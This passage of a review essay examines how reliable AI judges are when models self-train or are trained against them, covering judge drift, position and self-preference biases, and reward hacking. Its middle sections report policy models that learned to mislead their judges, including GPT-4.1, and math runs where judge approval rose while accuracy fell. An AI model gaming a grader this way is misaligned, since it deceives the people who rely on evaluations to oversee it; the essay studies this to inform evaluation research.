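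GPT-4 may share some of the judge's preferences, but it is a different model. A model's own approval would be much weaker evidence. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained small models on their own verdicts about school mathematics, with written reasoning suppressed. The approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

### How the judge drifted

The meta-judge soon developed strong biases. It chose the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also chose whichever judgment came first more often, up from 44% of the time to 68%. When the two judgments gave the same score, it chose the first one 88% of the time in the second round.

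The judge was then trained on these preferences. If generous judgments nearly always win, the judge learns to give high scores whether or not the response deserves them. Its average score for a fixed set of responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five in two rounds. It also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was instructed to use whole points. The team sees some benefit in this, because finer scores can separate responses of similar quality, but the scores had little room left to rise.

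The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the third and fourth, it trained the model only on pairs of responses. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 62.8% for the seed model to 66.6% after the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the end. The team suggests that the later models had adapted to model-written responses, while the test used responses written by people. If so, the judge's improvement did not carry over to human-written responses.

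The results for agreement with GPT-4 were similar. In one test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 then compared the two. The final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 64.50% of the time, against 64.44% for the Self-Rewarding baseline, which was trained without a meta-judge. The 12-point advantage that the paper highlights on this test comes from the second round and leaves out ties. By the fourth round, the difference on the same measure was less than one point.

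Meta-Rewarding did better on a fixed set of 170 pairs, with 57.4% agreement against 53.0% for the baseline. But the seed model had scored 56.0%, so four rounds of training improved agreement by the equivalent of two or three pairs.

The paper acknowledges much of this, including that the five-point scale causes frequent ties and makes further progress hard to detect near the top. It also reports that the meta-judge's position bias hindered improvement in the third round, and that the judge got little better at evaluating responses it had not written. It suggests a more detailed scoring system or direct comparisons between responses. Either might reduce ties, but neither would stop a meta-judge from passing its own biases to the judge.

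### Knowing when to stop

The more recent *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter loop and has a similar problem. It trains a judge that checks a response against a list of rules and answers yes or no for each. A copy of the same model grades the judge's reasoning, and this grade is the only reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every training step.

When the copy also answered yes or no, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. Training had made "yes" more likely in both roles. Liu and colleagues then had the copy give a grade from zero to four instead, and the judge's accuracy rose from 72% to 79% along with the reward.

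With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of difficult rules rose from 60.8% to 73.7% when the copy was updated, but only to 62.7% when it kept its original weights. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had made a similar case for training the judge along with the actor.

The improvement still had a limit. Accuracy on the difficult rules rose from 73.7% at about step 130 of 200 to 75.9% at the end of training, but by then accuracy on the full sets of rules had fallen from 95.3% to 89.7%. On a separate test of summaries, the correlation with human ratings had dropped to 0.345, below the untrained model's 0.422.

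Liu and colleagues chose when to stop training by tracking the judge's accuracy on the difficult rules and comparing the copy's grades with human-verified ones on 100 prompts. Based on accuracy alone, they would have continued training. The human-verified grades were not used in the reward, but the team needed them to see that the copy's grading had started to get worse.

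## Do AI judges stay reliable when models are trained to please them?

A fixed test of a judge uses answers from models that were never trained on that judge's scores. In training, a model learns to produce the kinds of answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A judge can therefore do well on the test and still be unreliable in training.

The best AI judges now pick the correct one of two answers about 96% of the time on a difficult test, and the order of the answers hardly affects many of them. But in a March 2026 experiment, a small model trained against an AI judge learned to mislead two much stronger judges as well.

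### Accuracy and bias on fixed tests

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. The judges scored similarly on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, agreeing with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, excluding pairs that people called ties. Their scores varied more on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. They ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

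Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on JudgeBench, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 95.6%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.2%. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people 84.1% of the time, about as often as the leaders did, but picked the correct answer only 66.4% of the time. So agreement with people's preferences is a poor guide to whether a judge can spot an error. The team switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so those seven may do better in normal use.

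To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that rate by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges when the team repeated a question, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is fair.

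The size of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off on MT-Bench, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of summaries, its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those cases and whichever came first in one.

Newer judges are less sensitive overall to the order of the two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers and counted how many verdicts changed, subtracting the number that changed when they repeated the question without swapping. By this measure, two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100, while five judges from 2026 each changed at most six.

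Length bias has changed direction in some tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but the five newer judges scored them lower, even when they were better. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench. In a medical test described below, however, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. This may not be bias, because longer medical answers may be more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria.

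Lukassen and colleagues found that other weaknesses have lasted. An emotional tone or an invented citation swayed the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions, so they may differ from the originals in more than tone.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. To separate the two, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The team's main measure of self-preference is:

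$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the rank a model gives its own answer, and the $r_k$ are the ranks the other seven models give that answer. If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, $D$ is 2.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, at 0.32 places, and GPT-5.6 Sol the largest, at 2.94. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, and naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the bias only slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the models respond to a familiar style or kind of evidence. The judges disagree with the panel, but physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not yet show which of them is right.

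A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself.

On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average of 30% of its vote, but gave other models' wrong answers slightly more. This tendency to vote for wrong answers, whichever model wrote them, accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. After correcting for it, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points on a set of general requests, down from 43.5.

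A model may vote for its own wrong answer because of self-preference or uncertainty. The difference matters for describing the judge, but less for self-training, because the wrong answer can enter the training data either way.

### Training a model against a judge

None of these tests shows what happens when a model has thousands of attempts to learn what a judge scores highly. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta Superintelligence Labs and Yale studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as correct. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from zero to nine, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores.

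Some of the small judges gave a score straight away. Others first wrote out their reasoning. The reasoning judges learned in two stages, first imitating the large judge's written reasoning and then practising with reinforcement learning. For a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a correct score $s$, the reward was:

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

An exact match earns 1, and a score that is off by three earns 0.89.

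The small judges then supplied the reward for training three other models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. At intervals, the large judge scored these models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The team could then assess each small judge by its agreement with the large judge on a fixed test (where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance) and by the large judge's scores for the models trained on its rewards.

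| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Large judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the large judge | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, both stages | 85.9 | High by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, both stages | 89.3 | High by the end |

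The fixed test did not predict the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement produced models that the large judge scored highly. Models trained against judges that didn't reason eventually earned close to nine out of nine from those judges, while the large judge's scores for the same models fell. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty for straying too far from the original model prevented the fall, though the larger judge delayed it.

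When Liu and colleagues read the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reasoning judges, they found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering the requests well. The results had looked like a success, with the large judge's scores rising slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. All 100 outputs the team inspected used the same strategy. The team rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to counter it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

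The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. It graded the models on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark on which Meta-Rewarding reported gains. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama model, trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to mislead its judges. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3.

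Meta-Rewarding's gains may be real, but a high score from an AI grader can't rule out reward hacking, even if the grader is a different model from the one used in training.

### When two judges agree

A second judge is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and each of two judges approves 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 81% of the good answers but only 1% of the bad ones, so about 99% of the answers they both approve are good. If they always make the same mistakes, that figure is 90%, the same as with one judge.

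Training can make even that figure too optimistic, because it favours whatever the judge approves. If the model comes to write mostly bad answers that both judges approve, their agreement is very weak evidence that an answer is good.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that judges share weaknesses. Models trained to please a small judge produced outputs that misled the large judge only when the small judge had learned to imitate the large one's reasoning. The small judge may have copied the large judge's weaknesses along with its skills, so that training against the small judge also found outputs that misled the large one. GPT-4.1 is a separate model from the large judge, but OpenAI developed both.

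Judges from different developers also share mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues compared LLM judges with a newer kind of judge, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The two kinds changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 in how easily each prompt misled them. GPT-4's low rating of Shepherd's correct objection may have been a similar failure.

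Mathematics allows a firmer test, because a program can check whether the answers improved. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on arithmetic word problems, using judges that could not see the correct answers. In 12 pairings of model and judge, no model's accuracy on new problems rose by more than four percentage points on average. The judges' approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one pairing, approval rose from 68% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

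Some of the mistakes that judges accepted were simple. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Better judges were harder to fool. Late in training, that 7-billion-parameter judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the others accepted 76% to 99%. Training with the better judge left accuracy where it started. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger of the two models improved by 5.4 points, though the smaller one showed no clear gain. In this experiment, a strong judge limited the damage but didn't replace known answers, which StepWiser also relies on.

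### Is checking easier than answering?

There is also a theoretical argument against relying on self-judgment. A model that judges its own answers has no facts beyond those it used to write them, so judging can help only if the model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference as the generation-verification gap. When answers are either right or wrong, the gap is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after checking them, minus the accuracy of all its answers.

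If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and its check passes right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, the gap is:

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} - p$$

With $p$ = 0.6, $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.6, about 69% of the kept answers are right, so the gap is about nine percentage points. If the check passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, and training on the kept answers teaches the model nothing about which answers are right.

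Song and colleagues found that models' accuracy on trivia questions barely changed when they checked their own answers. The largest Qwen2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and checking changed that by less than half a percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact gets little new information from checking its answer.

The gap can also be absent where checking should be easy. Checking a finished sudoku grid takes far less work than filling one in, but on small puzzles only the largest models gained anything from checking. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and its check raised this by 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained essentially nothing, perhaps because they lacked the reasoning needed to apply the rules, even with instructions for checking.

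Where there was a gap, self-training soon shrank it, almost to zero within two or three rounds on arithmetic word problems. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models couldn't recognise correct but unusual answers.

When one model checked another's answers, the gap was larger when the checker was more capable and smaller when the model writing the answers was more capable. A fixed checker therefore becomes less useful as the model it checks improves, which is the central difficulty of scalable oversight.

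These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the exact limits will have changed. Models can also get a training signal without a judge's verdict. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that a model's most common answer to each problem was more accurate than a single attempt on three test sets. Using the most common answer works for problems with short answers that a program can compare, but not for essays or safety reports. *Self-Taught Evaluators* gets its signal from pairs of responses in which one is intended to be better.

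### Training better judges

One reply to this evidence is that judges can improve too. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Weston co-authored but Golovneva did not, extended the synthetic-pair method to reinforcement learning. Of its 22,000 training pairs, 17,000 came from altered instructions, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, and 5,000 paired right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. The judge reasons in writing and earns a reward for choosing the intended winner. To reduce position bias, the team trained it on both orders of each pair, and in one version rewarded it only if it was right in both.

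The 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was right with the two answers shown in both orders. It also improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on a larger set of pairs with known correct answers, but hardly changed on a set of human preferences, from 65.9% to 66.3%.

J1's training reduced position bias without removing it. Rewarding consistency cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers from 36.8% to 28.7% for the 8-billion-parameter judge. The 70-billion-parameter judge, trained on both orders but without that reward, still changed about one verdict in five. A version that scored each answer separately avoids this bias, but sometimes gives both answers the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues used fixed tests and did not train another model against J1, so the results don't show how reliable it would be if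 a model were trained to please it.

Another option is to train judges on more, and more varied, data. For *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), Salesforce AI Research collected 2.5 million examples covering five kinds of evaluation, including comparing answers, rating them and checking single steps. It used them to train two judges, called FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The larger one outperformed specialised judges with more than 70 billion. Salesforce also used FARE to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which improved the trained models by up to 14.1%. This is evidence that a judge can be useful in training as well as on tests. But the work concentrates on reasoning, where correct answers are easier to establish than in creative writing.

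Judges also do better when they have a good answer to compare against. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that answers from leading models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and that human-written answers could improve even strong judges. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also the seed model for Meta-Rewarding, reached 58.7% on Arena-Hard after self-training with reference answers. These answers provide knowledge that the judge may lack, which partly addresses the argument of principle. But someone still has to supply them, and Arena-Hard scores come from an AI grader.

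### Bringing people back in

Golovneva later returned to human input in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper she co-wrote on training models with conversations from real users. The method uses each user's past conversations and the feedback users give in their own words, such as a complaint that an answer missed the point. The resulting models served individual users better than strong baselines did, and the feedback also improved reasoning. The experiments used a fixed set of conversations, but the team expects larger gains from a model that keeps learning while in use. They list richer and safer reward models among the next steps.

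Users know what they wanted and may find out whether the advice worked, so their feedback adds information that a model can't get by judging itself. That feedback is much weaker when users can't recognise a mistake. A patient who thanks a chatbot for a confident but wrong diagnosis gives it a misleading signal, as does a judge that approves a fluent wrong answer.

Weston and Foerster would involve people earlier, in the research itself. They want co-improvement to begin with AI research and later extend to other fields. People and AI systems would jointly develop safety procedures and the values and constraints that models should follow. Their proposal doesn't experimentally test whether people would catch an AI judge's mistakes. It could still help with the five safety tests, because a researcher who had helped design them would be more likely to notice a weakness shared by all five than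 one who saw only the finished report.
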